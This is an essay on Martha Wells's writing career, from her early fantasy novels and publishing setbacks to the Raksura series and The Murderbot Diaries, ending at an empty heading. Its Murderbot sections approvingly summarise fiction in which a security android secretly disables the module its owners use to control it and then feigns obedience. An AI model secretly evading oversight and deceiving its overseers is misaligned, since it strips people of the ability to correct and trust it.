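# Martha Wells: a writing career from The Element of Fire to The Murderbot Diaries

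## Anthropology, programming and the first fantasy novels, to 2000

Martha Wells, born in Fort Worth, Texas, on 1 September 1964, is an American writer of fantasy and science fiction. Most readers know her for *The Murderbot Diaries*, a series about a security android that frees itself from its owners' control and prefers watching television to almost anything else. The series began in 2017 with the novella *All Systems Red*. By then Wells had been publishing novels for 24 years, and most of her career has been in fantasy, according to *Wells, Martha*, her entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction.

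*All Systems Red* won the field's three best-known annual prizes. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote for the Hugo Awards, members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association vote for the Nebulas, and *Locus* magazine decides the Locus Awards by a readers' poll. Of the three, only the Nebula is relevant to Wells's career before 2000, and only on one occasion.

### Learning to write at Texas A&M

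Wells wrote her first stories, about Godzilla, in elementary school. She told Liz Bourke (2013), in the interview *Sleeps With Monsters*, that they came with maps of Monster Island, nearly six feet wide, on sheets of typing paper. Her parents did not much like going to the cinema, so she followed films through tie-ins, licensed fiction set in a world someone else owns. In Locus' *Martha Wells*, a 2018 interview, she recalled reading the *Star Wars* novelisation before she saw the film. She got the idea that a woman could write for a living from Erma Bombeck, whose books of domestic humour her mother owned.

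At about 15, Wells found other fans through an advertisement in the back of *Starlog*, a science fiction film magazine. The advertisement led her to a fanzine (an amateur magazine that fans make for each other) about Harrison Ford, and the flyers tucked into it led her to more. In *First Book Friday*, a guest column on the novelist Jim C. Hines's blog, she admitted that she chose Texas A&M "solely" because *Starlog*'s directory of active fan groups listed it and because its students ran a convention, a reason her parents never knew.

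The convention was AggieCon, which students founded in 1969. Texas A&M University's *Gaming And Cosplay Fans Unite For AggieCon 53* (2024) describes it as the oldest student-run fan convention in the world. Wells joined Cepheid Variable, the club that runs it, and chaired the 17th AggieCon in 1986, according to Fancyclopedia's *Martha Wells*. She told Bourke that nearly all the committee and convention chairs in her four years as a member were women, and that she first encountered hostility towards women in fandom when she went online in the early 1990s.

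She was also writing fan fiction, and in Fanlore's *WriterCon Q&A*, a 2009 interview, she mentions that *Star Wars* fanzines printed some of it. Writing it gave her practice. She told *Locus* that the first time she tried a scene with more than two people talking, she had to draw a diagram of where everyone stood in the room, start with two of them, and bring the others in one at a time. She never had trouble with such scenes again, and she still teaches the trick to workshop students.

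Wells had told people she would major in journalism, which seemed to her the closest subject to writing fiction, but her formal teaching in fiction came from outside her degree. Through the university's open community classes, she took a course on writing science fiction and fantasy taught by the science fiction writer Steven Gould, later the author of *Jumper*. She attended more workshops over the next eight years, including Turkey City in Texas, where the novelist Bruce Sterling gave her what she calls some of the best advice she has heard anyone give. She eventually joined a regular writers' group with Gould, Laura Mixon and Rory Harper. Throughout this time she sent stories to magazines but sold none. She now thinks that was lucky, because no writer wants to be associated with a derivative early story for decades.

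Wells finished a degree in anthropology in 1986. When the French site Actusf asked her in 2007 what she liked about fantasy, she first mentioned the degree and her liking for folklore and mythology. She then said she enjoyed making a culture out of elements of real ones and working out what myths and magic its people would have. In *Worldbuilding with Martha Wells*, Wells (2016) denied having any set process and did not mention anthropology. She did say that a world shapes its people's bodies, goals and problems, and what they have to do to survive, a principle an anthropologist would recognise, so she has to invent character and setting together. She has also given Texas some of the credit, telling the local magazine Insite Brazos Valley that in places like Galveston Island the layers of history are still visible, along with their effects on the people who live there.

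### *The Element of Fire* (1993)

Her first full-time job was at the Ocean Drilling Program, an international project that drilled cores from the sea floor and ran its scientific operations from Texas A&M. She did computer support and some programming in COBOL, a language for business data processing. Her office was tiny and full of mainframes, with cold air blasting down and a ceiling air cleaner that made popping noises. She wrote the novel there while she waited for programs to run. She had no computer at home, so in the evenings and at weekends she marked up print-outs and wrote new passages by hand. She got used to writing with noise in that office, and told *Locus* that she now writes with the television on. Years later, she drew on her programming experience for Murderbot.

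The dates Wells has given for writing The Element of Fire are not quite consistent. Insite Brazos Valley reports that she started it shortly after graduating in 1986. In a 2012 interview with the blog terribleminds, she said that it took a year and that she was around 27. But she turned 27 in September 1991, and by her own account the book sold two years before its publication in July 1993, so she must have finished it at 26 or a little earlier. She probably started slowly in the late 1980s and wrote most of it around 1990. She has said that people found it cute that she thought she was writing a novel, and assumed that it ought to be a romance.

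An agent looking for clients had contacted Gould, who passed on Wells's phone number when her book was about half done. The agent read that half and agreed to represent the whole. The Battalion, the Texas A&M student newspaper, has the fullest account of what followed. An editor at Ballantine wanted to buy the novel, but the editorial board refused because it had enough first novels for the year and had already bought something similar. Tor then offered $3,000, more than Wells had ever made at one time. The draft contract required her to return the advance if Tor decided not to publish. She would have had to sell her car to repay it, and she held out against that clause. The contract and two rounds of revision took two years.

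The novel takes place in Ile-Rien, a kingdom where young King Roland is on the throne but his mother, the Dowager Queen Ravenna, rules in practice. A sorcerer named Urbain Grandier is using the country as a base for revenge on his homeland, where an inquisition against magic persecuted him. The court sorcerer's death weakens the palace's defences against the Fayre, the hostile fairy peoples. Then Kade Carrion, the king's illegitimate half-sister and the daughter of a Fayre queen, returns after years of banishment. Thomas Boniface, captain of the Queen's Guard and Ravenna's former lover, has to protect the kingdom.

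Wells loved Richard Lester's *Three Musketeers* films, with their grimy, lively Paris, and had gone on to read Dumas. She told Actusf that too much fantasy of the time took place in a generic medieval England without much flavour. She wanted a slightly later period, when firearms and printing presses were still developing, so that she could work them in with the magic. She based Ile-Rien on 17th-century France, with touches of London and Vienna and fairy lore from Britain. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Element of Fire* (1993) still called the country "medieval-like", but praised the characters and the mix of the magical with the mundane. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction places the book near the fantasy of manners, in which rank, etiquette and intrigue matter as much as spells.

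According to Wells's *About the Author* page, the novel was a finalist for the 1993 Compton Crook Award, a prize for first novels, and a runner-up for the 1994 Crawford Award, which goes to new fantasy writers. She disliked only the cover copy, which she did not see before publication. It used the word "rollicking" and made a book with a lot of death in it sound like a comedy.

### *City of Bones* (1995)

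*City of Bones* was Wells's second novel, though some press pieces call it her debut. Publishers Weekly's *City of Bones* (1995), a review from the week before publication, gives the correct order.

Wells set City of Bones in a new world rather than in Ile-Rien. A thousand years before the story opens, a catastrophe of fire and lava turned most of this world into a waste of rock and sand. The city of Charisat stands at the edge of the waste. It has eight tiers, with severe poverty at the bottom and the ruling Elector, the Patricians and the Warders at the top. The Warders have mental powers that can drive them mad. Khat lives on the sixth tier. He belongs to the kris, a humanoid people whom the Ancients created to survive the desert, and this gives him a lower social standing than Sagai, his foreign-born human partner. They deal in relics of the Ancients. A Warder named Elen forces them to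 hunt for particular relics for her master, who believes he can assemble them into an engine that will multiply his powers.

Khat and Elen work out that the Ancients wrecked the world while fighting off an invasion by predatory beings from another reality, and that the engine would let those beings in again. The Master Warder refuses to believe it. If Wells's degree influenced any of her early books, it was probably this one, in which the hero makes his living from artefacts and the outcome depends on reading them correctly. Black Gate's *A Review of City of Bones by Martha Wells* describes Khat as an unlicensed archaeologist for profit, and its reviewer was pleased to find a fantasy not based on medieval Europe.

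Reviewers praised *City of Bones* but disagreed about what kind of book it was. *Publishers Weekly* described it as a science fiction adventure that also drew on fantasy and horror, while *Library Journal*, in a line that Reactor reprints, stressed the Middle Eastern legends. *Kirkus Reviews* called it "a bravura performance" and "stunningly original in concept", and later held Wells's next novel to that standard. But the book is not among the award nominations listed on Wells's own page.

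### *The Death of the Necromancer* (1998)

For her third novel, Wells moved from Tor to Avon Eos and returned to Ile-Rien, about two centuries after the events of The Element of Fire. Nicholas Valiarde is an art importer who is secretly Donatien, the kingdom's most celebrated thief. He steals to fund his plan to destroy Count Montesq, who had Nicholas's guardian, Edouard Viller, executed on a false charge of necromancy. His helpers include an actress, a former Guards captain and a sorcerer addicted to opium. Their plan is disrupted by a spiritualist, Doctor Octave, who apparently has a device of Viller's for contacting the dead, and bodies begin to turn up. The trail leads to Constant Macob, a necromancer who has been dead for 200 years and is gathering the power to come back.

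Wells loved Sherlock Holmes and wanted to write a mystery set in that period. She aged Vienne, the capital of Ile-Rien, instead of inventing a new city. She had based Vienne on 17th-century Paris, so she read about Baron Haussmann's rebuilding of Paris in the 19th century to work out how hers might change over two hundred years. In *The Element of Fire* the city wall is a fortification. By the time of the mystery, shops and offices have grown right up against it, and suburbs and estates spread out beyond. Gas lamps light the streets and steam trains run. When Bourke remarked that most fantasy worlds stand still between books, Wells answered that people in Ile-Rien had to construct and develop magic as they did technology, so the country should change as a real culture would. The later Fall of Ile-Rien trilogy is set in an age of telephones and ocean liners.

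The mystery gave her trouble because it had a large cast and a plot whose clues had to add up. She calls herself a "pantser", a writer who works without a plan, and she had written the first two novels that way. About three-quarters of the way through this one, she told *Locus*, she was "so in over my head" that she went back to the beginning, reread everything and outlined what she had already written. She thinks such difficulties prepare a writer for more complicated stories, much as the diagram of the crowded room had helped her in college.

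Wells told terribleminds that Nicholas was both her favourite character and the most difficult to write. She wanted a hero who would be the antagonist in most books, someone like Sherlock Holmes's enemy Moriarty, and his reactions were very different from her own. In one scene he crosses the square where his guardian was hanged. In her first draft he looked away from the spot. That felt wrong to her, and after more revision she understood that Nicholas would have gone there every day until he could look at it and feel nothing.

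The Kirkus reviewer admired the plotting and characters of *The Death of the Necromancer* but found it less original than *City of Bones*. That seems fair, since a gaslit city with a master thief and a great detective is more familiar than Charisat. Publishers Weekly's 1998 review praised the detailed world and the many layers of intrigue. *Library Journal* listed the novel among the year's best genre fiction, and it reached the final ballot for the 1998 Nebula. Wells's mother had just been diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease, and Wells has called the nomination one of the few good things that happened to her that year.

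### *Wheel of the Infinite* (2000)

The fourth novel is a standalone. Every year in Duvalpore, the temple city of the Celestial Empire, priests called the Voices of the Ancestors remake the Wheel of the Infinite, a sand image that determines the shape of reality. This year they are performing the greater rite, held once a century. They have summoned Maskelle, whom they exiled for murder and treachery. She speaks for the Adversary, the champion of justice, which many lands revile as a demon. She travels with a troupe of actors, a cursed puppet in a box and a swordsman named Rian. In Duvalpore a black stain keeps spreading across the sand, and no magic can clear it. Somebody has built a second Wheel to rewrite the world. Maskelle also privately fears that the Adversary may have gone mad.

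Wells made Maskelle an older heroine to argue against an idea she had seen in an old film, that women past a certain age should retire from life, and from sex in particular. She wanted a heroine who was still a force in the lives of those around her, and had first attempted this with Ravenna, a supporting character. The setting is also less European than those of her earlier books. The Strange Horizons reviewer finds echoes of South and Southeast Asia in the empire and of Tibetan practice in its religion, without any one-to-one copying, and notes that Rian, who is white, is unusual among the brown-skinned peoples.

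Maskelle has dark brown skin, but the publisher made her grey in the original cover printing. The artist, Donato Giancola, insisted on brown and got the colour changed. Wells heard about this only later.

Kirkus Reviews gave *Wheel of the Infinite* a starred review and praised Wells for daring to be different in a field full of "clones, retreads, and solipsistic doorstoppers". The novel received no award nominations at the time, and in 2007 Wells told Actusf that the 1998 Nebula ballot was still the only major one she had ever been on. Bourke could not remember especially liking the novel when she first read it as a student, but in her 2013 *Sleeps With Monsters* column on the book she wrote that she was "utterly in love" with it. Tor reissued it in a revised edition in 2024, the same year as the two Ile-Rien books.

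## A lost publisher, the Raksura books and tie-in writing, 2001 to 2018

By 2000 Wells had published four novels, one of them a Nebula finalist, and had a contract with Avon Eos for her first trilogy. Ten years later she had cancelled her upcoming convention appearances and was trying to work out what else to do with her life.

### How her career nearly ended

In an essay on persistence for the website The Mary Sue, Wells (2020) dated the decline from HarperCollins's purchase of Avon Eos. She told Andrew Liptak in a 2021 interview, *Martha Wells on writing an anxious, relatable killbot*, that the sale went through before *Wheel of the Infinite* came out. She said HarperCollins did not support the line as Eos had, and her books sold poorly.

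The Fall of Ile-Rien trilogy suffered most. It began in 2003 with *The Wizard Hunters*, continued a year later with *The Ships of Air* and ended in 2005 with *The Gate of Gods*. The trilogy brings what The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls inter-dimensional conflict into the setting of her earlier Ile-Rien books. Ile-Rien is losing a war against the Gardier, whose airships appear from nowhere. Tremaine Valiarde, daughter of the master thief in *The Death of the Necromancer*, owns a magical sphere that she played with as a child. It carries her to another world, where the Gardier have a base and where she meets Ilias and Giliead, whose people fear all sorcerers. Wells wrote in her essay that HarperCollins in effect let the books "sink without a trace". The publisher dropped her after the last volume.

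Wells gives no sales figures, and neither the essay nor the interview includes HarperCollins's side, so it is hard to say how far the publisher was to blame for the failure. The order of events does fit her account, since Eos had bought the trilogy and a different management had to sell it.

Wells published two licensed novels, some short stories and some articles in 2006 and 2007, which hid the problem for a while. After that she could not sell anything new. She had just left a day job that she calls toxic, her depression and anxiety were getting worse, and each novel she started stalled within a few chapters. She went back to fan fiction, which made writing fun again, and then began *The Cloud Roads*, the first of the Raksura books.

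She now needed an agent. One had approached her when *The Death of the Necromancer* came out, and she spent a long time querying that agency, until an assistant told her it wanted only established authors. A writer friend's recommendations led her to Jennifer Jackson of the Donald Maass Literary Agency, who took the book on. Publishers rejected it for two years. Wells kept writing and worked on the sequel, but she could not afford to travel to the larger conventions, where she might have reminded editors of her work.

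Wells attributes those years to how people in the business treated her, as well as to one publisher's neglect. She writes that they made it clear she was expected to "maybe self-publish a little and then go away", and that she began to believe them. She does not name anyone. She says such treatment is much worse for writers of colour, for LGBTQ writers and for anyone who does not look like Rick Castle, the handsome male novelist in the television series *Castle*.

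She did self-publish a little. As the rights to her first four novels came back to her, she tried to interest publishers in reprinting them, perhaps in a package with a new book, but none wanted them. She told Bourke in *Sleeps With Monsters* that she therefore published *The Element of Fire* and *City of Bones* as print-on-demand books, and later sold all four novels as e-books at $2.99 each. She had no computer file of the finished *Wheel of the Infinite*, so she cut up a hardcover and scanned it page by page, feeling like "a book murderer". She held back *The Death of the Necromancer* until February 2013 because she still hoped a publisher would take it.

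Night Shade Books bought *The Cloud Roads* in the summer of 2010, when Wells was ready to end her career, and published it in March 2011, exactly four years after her previous novel. Hardly anyone seemed to remember her earlier novels, and she compares the experience to a debut without the excitement that publishers and readers have for new writers. It was months before she heard of a stranger reading the book. She says she feels lucky rather than triumphant, because other writers who should have come back did not.

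### The Books of the Raksura

The series has five novels and two collections of shorter fiction: *The Cloud Roads* (2011), *The Serpent Sea* and *The Siren Depths* (both 2012), *Stories of the Raksura* in two volumes (2014 and 2015), *The Edge of Worlds* (2016) and *The Harbors of the Sun* (2017). It has no human characters. Dozens of intelligent species live on land, in the sea and in the air of a place some of them call the Three Worlds.

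Moon, the hero, can change from a form that passes among the ground-dwelling peoples into a scaled, winged predator with claws. He lost his family as a child and has wandered for more than thirty years without learning what he is. He most resembles the Fell, who use telepathic manipulation to get into cities and then eat the inhabitants, so he hides his winged form. At the start of *The Cloud Roads*, the villagers he lives with discover it and try to kill him, and a stranger called Stone rescues him. *Sky's the Limit* (2015), a review of the series, describes Stone as both sceptical and horrified that Moon does not know his own species. Stone tells Moon that he is a Raksura and a consort, and that the court of Indigo Cloud badly needs a consort for its young queen, Jade.

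A court is a large extended family that raises its children in common. Its winged members, the Aeriat, are queens, consorts and warriors. Queens rule and are the most dangerous fighters. Consorts are the fertile Aeriat males, and their only role is to be a queen's mate. Warriors may be of either sex but cannot have children, and the females are bigger and stronger than the males. The wingless Arbora do most of the court's other work, as teachers, hunters, soldiers and mentors. Arbora can choose among teaching, hunting and soldiering and change later, but mentors are born to their position because it requires magic.

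In *Guest Post*, a 2012 conversation on the novelist Laura Anne Gilman's website, Wells said that she had started with a fairly simple blueprint and let Raksura society develop as Moon found out more about it. She began with reproduction and carefully worked out its consequences, as she explained to Tansy Hoskins in *Martha Wells discusses the tradition of women in SF/F with Tansy Hoskins*. Queens and female Arbora decide for themselves whether to conceive, and warriors are infertile, so no child is unplanned and somebody is always there to look after it. She thought such people would never have developed anxieties about sex and would not be monogamous. She also did not want to write another patriarchal society. Once she had made the queens the strongest Raksura, it seemed to follow that female warriors would outmatch male ones. She was reluctant to call the Raksura bisexual or polyamorous,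 since those words describe humans, and suggested that one could define the warriors as a third gender.

Raksura society is the best example in Wells's work of how she used her anthropology degree. She starts with the Raksura's biology and the way they raise children, works out their customs from these, and then puts a character in a position where the customs hurt him. Raksuran reproductive biology frees most of the court from sexual taboos but leaves consorts very little freedom. In a guest post for the blog Fantasy Book Cafe, Wells wrote that Raksura expect consorts to be seen and not heard. To belong anywhere, Moon has to accept what is basically an arranged marriage to Jade, and his influence afterwards will depend largely on her. Pearl, the reigning queen, and her faction do not want him, and until the court accepts him he has no status or protection. A human princess in a historical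 novel might be in much the same position, and Wells found that she had to keep checking her own assumptions about strength and sexual politics to write it from Moon's point of view. One reader remarked online that it took a while to realise that Stone, the oldest and most formidable male in the court, is a dowager.

Wells wanted Indigo Cloud to be as strange to the reader as it is to Moon. His ignorance gives the other characters a reason to explain things, but as the novelist Kali Wallace points out in *Comfort, Connection, and Community in Martha Wells’ Books of the Raksura* (2020), he lies when honesty would serve him better and fails to ask questions whose answers would solve his problems. Wells told Bourke that some of this has a biological cause. Moon has lived about 35 to 40 years, but Raksura age differently, and mentally he is around 20. This approach can put readers off at the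 beginning. Two readers who replied to Wallace had given up on *The Cloud Roads* at their first attempt, and one of them thought all the lying was to blame.

In her second essay, *You Can’t Eat Something That Talks* (2020), Wallace turns from Moon to the other peoples of the Three Worlds. The title comes from a scene in *The Harbors of the Sun* in which Moon meets an irritating plant with a head like an aster. He decides he cannot eat it because it talks. To him, anyone he can communicate with is a person, and he never thinks about it more deeply. Other species are less generous and treat Raksura as specimens, savages or Fell.

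Wallace also notices that the Raksura do not rank societies. Their neighbours, the Kek, live in wooden huts and use wooden tools, but no Raksura considers them less advanced than the builders of great cities. Some other peoples in the books believe that every culture has to advance through the same stages, and the Raksura find them tiresome. Wallace says she is no anthropologist, but this belief has a history in anthropology, Wells's own subject. Lewis Henry Morgan and other 19th-century anthropologists arranged societies in stages from savagery through barbarism to civilisation, and their successors rejected the scheme.

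She is less convincing on class. She argues that the Raksuran division of labour does not correspond to any class system, citing a scene in which somebody has to explain to a Raksura what servants are. A reader objected that queens plainly rule, that consorts come close behind them and that the sterile warriors count for less. Wells calls the Aeriat "royal". The Raksura have no money or servants, so nobody is rich, but they do have a hereditary aristocracy. Wallace concedes some of this when she describes the society as rigid, with leaders defined by biology and almost no movement between roles, although the Arbora move between roles whenever they like.

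In the first three novels, Moon learns to live with what Wells, in an interview with Gizmodo Australia, called his "new, large, dysfunctional family". The last two form a single story. In *The Edge of Worlds*, the whole court dreams that the Fell are destroying their home, and Moon and Jade join an expedition of archaeologists to a sealed ancient city that may hold weapons. *The Harbors of the Sun* begins with the court scattered, some of its members captured and the Fell preparing a massive attack. Wells had the idea for *All Systems Red* while finishing the draft of *The Harbors of the Sun*. She told Bourke that if she ever returned to the Raksura after a very long gap, the changes would all be biological, whereas Ile-Rien had acquired gas lamps and trains.

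Critics liked the world more consistently than they liked the plots. Night Shade's publicity for the series, reproduced by the bookseller Fishpond, includes only praise. It quotes *The New York Times* calling Wells "a master worldbuilder" and the novelist N. K. Jemisin, who also praised the characters and the adventure and called the result "that rarest of fantasies: fresh and surprising". The Publishers Weekly reviewer of *The Edge of Worlds* complained that the party takes too long to reach the mysterious island, and that squabbles and minor dangers overshadow the unearthly setting. Skiffy and Fanty's reviewer of the same novel enjoyed the family dynamics and thought the action scenes revealed character. The Strange Horizons reviewer of *The Harbors of the Sun*, who disclosed sharing an editor with Wells, found it hard to assess because it was the seventh book in a series and a direct sequel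 to the sixth. This limits the later books, which few people could read on their own.

In 2018 the Raksura series was a finalist for the Hugo Award for Best Series, and *All Systems Red* was a finalist for Best Novella. These were Wells's first appearances on a Hugo ballot. Because both came in the same year, one cannot tell how many voters had found the Raksura books through Murderbot.

### Tie-ins and the Emilie novels

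Wells's last novels before the gap were licensed fiction, as was some of her work after it. *About the Author* lists *Stargate Atlantis: Reliquary* (March 2006), *Stargate Atlantis: Entanglement* (March 2007) and *Star Wars: Razor's Edge* (September 2013). These three novels were her only book-length science fiction before Murderbot, apart from *City of Bones*, which some reviewers read as science fiction. In 2018 she was lead story writer for Dominaria, an expansion of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*.

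Wells told Locus that she was a huge *Star Wars* fan at 13 and still remembered the excitement when Brian Daley's first novel about Han Solo came out. When she wrote tie-ins herself, she felt a pressure that she never felt with her own books, even late in a series. The story had to fit a world that viewers already knew, the characters had to sound like themselves, and she still had to find something new and fun to do with them. She told Bourke that for this reason she would not consider a tie-in unless she was already a big fan of the show or film.

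The work also required outlines, which suited her badly because she normally writes without a plan. She told Liptak that the outlines "just have not been all that helpful", because she cannot invent a complicated action scene that makes sense until she is writing it. She does not think of all the variables in an outline, and would then find that the scene she had planned was not going to work.

*Emilie and the Hollow World* (2013) and *Emilie and the Sky World* (2014) are young adult fantasies. Wells had worked on the first while publishers were rejecting *The Cloud Roads*. Emilie was her first main character with almost no experience of life, so Wells had to keep in mind that the girl had never seen real violence, been in physical danger or watched anyone die.

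### "Unbury the Future"

On 5 November 2017 Wells was toastmaster at the World Fantasy Convention, whose theme was secret histories. In her speech, which she published as *Unbury the Future* (2017), she applied the phrase to people left out of the history of fantasy, comics and film. She said that women, people of colour and LGBT creators had always been there, but that others had repeatedly "disappeared" them, sometimes deliberately and sometimes by forgetting them.

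She began with the science fiction and fantasy stories that American newspapers printed in the late 1800s. Historians know a few of the writers, such as Aurelia Hadley Mohl and Mollie Moore Davis, but the paper has crumbled and nobody can say how many others there were. Then she turned to the pulp magazine *Weird Tales*. Around a hundred women wrote for it, many under their full names, though as a girl she had believed that C. L. Moore was the only one. The magazine also had a woman editor, Dorothy McIlwraith. Pauline Hopkins, an African American writer, had published a fantasy adventure in a magazine as early as 1903.

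Most of her examples of deliberate suppression came from publishing and comics. In 1947 Orrin C. Evans could not publish more issues of *All-Negro Comics* because nobody would sell him newsprint. The Comics Code of 1954 removed most people of colour and most angry, violent women from comics. Entertaining Comics refused to turn a black astronaut white. Wells said the censorship eventually drove the company out of business, but it survived by publishing *Mad*. In 1974 Andre Norton, whose books Wells had grown up reading, discovered that a copy-editor had made the three black main characters of her children's novel *Lavender Green Magic* white.

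Wells gave the film industry as a larger-scale example. According to her, women wrote half of all films between 1911 and 1928. By the 1940s the few who were left at MGM worked without credit and were strongly encouraged to let people think they were secretaries. Frances Marion won two Academy Awards but was later forgotten. Oscar Micheaux, who wrote, directed and produced at least 40 films, had to work in a black film industry entirely separate from Hollywood. Most of Wells's examples of forgotten people came from science, including the African American women who calculated trajectories for NASA and the women pilots who took the same tests as the male astronauts in the 1960s.

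The speech moves quickly between cases that do not all prove the same thing. Norton's case involves one copy-editor and one book. It is much less clear who erased the women of *Weird Tales*, and Wells says only that everybody knew about them "up until somehow they didn't". Still, the large number of women in the magazine is enough to refute the belief she was attacking, that women are newcomers to the field.

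Before the speech, Wells complained to Hoskins that many people now thought women had started writing science fiction and fantasy within the past ten years, when they had always written it, especially in the 1970s, 80s and 90s. Her own first three novels came out in the 1990s, and readers had forgotten them by the time *The Cloud Roads* appeared. She did not mention this in the speech, but she did say that you do the work and try to forget that there are people "wishing you out of existence".

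She proposed research as the remedy. She doubted that the internet alone would preserve this history, because people can look up a forgotten woman on Wikipedia only if they remember her name. She recommended Eric Leif Davin's *Partners in Wonder*, on women in early science fiction, Cari Beauchamp's *Without Lying Down*, on the women of early Hollywood, and Nisi Shawl's series of articles on the history of black science fiction.

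## The Murderbot Diaries and their awards, 2016 to 2024

*All Systems Red* came out in May 2017, the same year as the last Raksura novel. Wells had expected it to be a sad short story about a security android that has secretly freed itself and has to reveal this to save the people it is guarding.

### Writing *All Systems Red*

Wells had the idea in 2016, and told Liptak it was the kind a writer wants to write down at once. She meant to make a few notes on the plot but wrote five pages of the story. She began with the scene in which Dr Mensah, the leader of a survey team, knocks on the door of the android's cubicle. She still had to finish *The Harbors of the Sun*, and returned to the novella the day after she completed that draft. A back injury interrupted her, but she finished the novella's first draft in less than a month. Her later Murderbot novellas took about three months each.

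Wells thinks Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* probably influenced her. Its narrator is a starship's mind, confined to a single human body it would not have chosen. Her mood that year was another influence. She was "really angry" about the news and needed an outlet for it, and she was also depressed and did not want to be in the world she was living in. Streaming services offered as much television as anyone could want, at any hour. It occurred to her that a partly mechanical being connected directly to all those programmes could go on a rampage or just watch for thousands of hours, and that choice became the first line of the book.

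### SecUnits, the Corporation Rim and Preservation

The narrator is a SecUnit, a guard made of machine parts and human tissue. It has a human face and shape but no sex organs, and the books call it "it". The stories begin in the Corporation Rim, a region of space where companies control almost everything and compete for planets and indentured labour. Companies there lease out SecUnits as bodyguards. SecUnits are self-aware and have emotions, but they are legally equipment. *Murderbot, an Autistic-Coded Robot Done Right* (2022), an essay by an autistic reader, describes them as slaves built in a laboratory. Their owners do not trust them, so every SecUnit contains a governor module, which punishes it with pain or death if it disobeys.

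Mensah's team comes from Preservation, an independent planet outside the Rim. They are surveying a new world, and the company that supplies their equipment has sent a SecUnit with them. Somebody has removed the dangerous animals from their survey data and parts of the terrain from their maps. Then they find that the members of the only other expedition they know of are dead. Their SecUnit, which privately calls itself Murderbot, disabled its governor module long ago and has only been pretending to obey, and it cannot protect them without revealing this.

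Mensah buys Murderbot at the end so that it can live freely on Preservation. Murderbot is grateful but does not want anyone else deciding its future, so it slips away on a cargo ship. In *All About Murderbot with Martha Wells*, a podcast interview for a romance review site, Wells told Sarah Wendell that Mensah had "a bit of the savior complex" at first. If Murderbot had stayed, Wells said, it would have been "like trading up to a nicer captor", and the two could not have become friends as equals.

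Wells does not like to call the Rim a dystopia or Preservation a utopia. In a 2025 Scientific American interview, *We're Light-Years Away from True Artificial Intelligence, Says Murderbot Author Martha Wells*, she said that people stop trying to fix a place once they call it a dystopia, and stop looking for faults in a place they call a utopia. People on Preservation have prejudices, but they are working on them. The opening chapter of *Fugitive Telemetry*, reprinted in KBIA's *'Murderbot' Is Not Your Typical AI* (2021), shows an example. Murderbot examines a corpse on Preservation's space station, and the senior security officer looks annoyed, as she always does around Murderbot.

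### The killings behind the name

Murderbot took its name from a massacre that it only vaguely remembers, in which it killed 57 people. Some press summaries get the order of events wrong. In the introduction to his interview, for example, Liptak writes that Murderbot killed people shortly after it hacked its governor module, which implies that freedom made it dangerous.

In the books, Murderbot's killings come before its hack. It tells Mensah's team in *All Systems Red* that its governor module malfunctioned, that it lost control of itself and killed its clients, and that it hacked the replacement module so this could not happen again. It is easy to reverse the order, because Murderbot remarks in the opening sentence that it could have become a mass murderer after the hack but discovered the entertainment channels instead.

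Murderbot is not sure either whether the hack or the killings came first. The company wiped its memory, though a wipe cannot completely clear the human neural tissue, and Murderbot fears that it may have hacked the module in order to kill. In *Artificial Condition* it returns to the mining moon where the massacre happened and learns that a rival mining group had sabotaged the installation with malicious code. Wells told Wendell that the rivals meant the code as a fairly innocuous trick, but whoever wrote it made a mistake, and it sent the SecUnits berserk. The installation's ComfortUnits, similar constructs that companies hire out for sex, died trying to stop them.

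When Wendell passed on a listener's question about whether one event or many led to the hack, Wells answered that the effect was cumulative. Murderbot already had to follow every order, and the bad download, which took away even that much control, was the last straw. It then came across code it was not supposed to see and used it to work out how to disable the module. Wells also sees this as a metaphor for adolescence, when something stops you from doing things you want to do and could do. For humans, the obstacle is usually yourself.

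*All Systems Red* opens more than 35,000 hours, or about four years, after the hack. Murderbot has spent nearly as many hours on serials, films, plays, books and music while still doing its job. Wells has dealt with anxiety and depression all her life and has always used stories to escape from them. She told KBIA that she found it easy to imagine a being in a terrible situation "falling into it to stay sane", and she repeated the point in Reactor's *Martha Wells on Platform Decay, Found Families, and What's Next for Murderbot*. Murderbot also borrows rescue plans from adventure shows, and it learned most of what it knows about life outside its contracts from the screen, though some of that is wrong. Wells wanted readers to learn about the world at the same pace as Murderbot.

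### A machine that does not want to be human

Wells had grown tired of stories in which an artificial intelligence longs to become human. She admires some writers who have handled the theme well, and singled out Annalee Newitz's novel *Autonomous*, in which an AI falls in love with a human as far as it is able to. But she doubted that a mind used to many systems and viewpoints at once would give them up for one body just to have physical sensations. She told KBIA she was after "what an AI would actually want to do". Murderbot does not particularly like humans, though it likes their stories and, increasingly, a few individuals. It gets little pleasure from its organic parts and would rather be rid of them.

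In *Artificial Condition*, Murderbot has to pass for an augmented human, a person with built-in technology, to get into a mining installation. A research ship offers to operate on it. Murderbot accepts enough changes for the disguise but refuses the more drastic ones, which would have given it sexual parts.

Murderbot names the ship ART, short for Asshole Research Transport. In the first draft, ART was a friendly ship with a medical bay that appeared only in a paragraph of backstory. The plot was not working, and Wells realised that this paragraph was more interesting than the rest, so she started again and wrote Murderbot's meeting with ART in full. ART came alive as soon as the two began to talk. Wells has since said that ART is probably the love of Murderbot's life, although neither of them would see it that way.

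Murderbot and ART differ in their materials and upbringing. Murderbot relies on human neural tissue, which Wells gives as the reason it suffers from anxiety and depression. ART has no such tissue. The university that built ART starts its ship minds as babies and raises them in families to avoid producing the murderous machine of popular fiction, and ART grew up with a girl called Iris as its sibling. Wells's favourite description of ART came from somebody online, who said it is what Skynet, the machine that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, would be if it "was an academic with a family". Because Murderbot had the worse of both, comparing it with ART does not show how much of the contrast comes from the tissue and how much from the upbringing.

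Wells did little research into real AI for the series and drew instead on her years as a programmer. She remembered, for instance, how an unfinished update can destroy everything, and the massacre at the mine is much the same kind of accident, except that it kills people. Her background also shows in how Murderbot thinks. When it examines the corpse in *Fugitive Telemetry*, it compares its scan with archived data, estimates the time of death, converts the query and results into a report that humans can read, and sends this to the officer. Meanwhile, a group of drones supplies video from above. So many viewpoints make the fight scenes hard to write.

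Wells told Locus in 2024 that the narrator's inner voice is very similar to her own. Readers asked her how she had portrayed neurodiversity so well. She told Scientific American that she had thought everyone's mind worked that way, and that she learned she was probably autistic only after they asked.

### How one novella became a series

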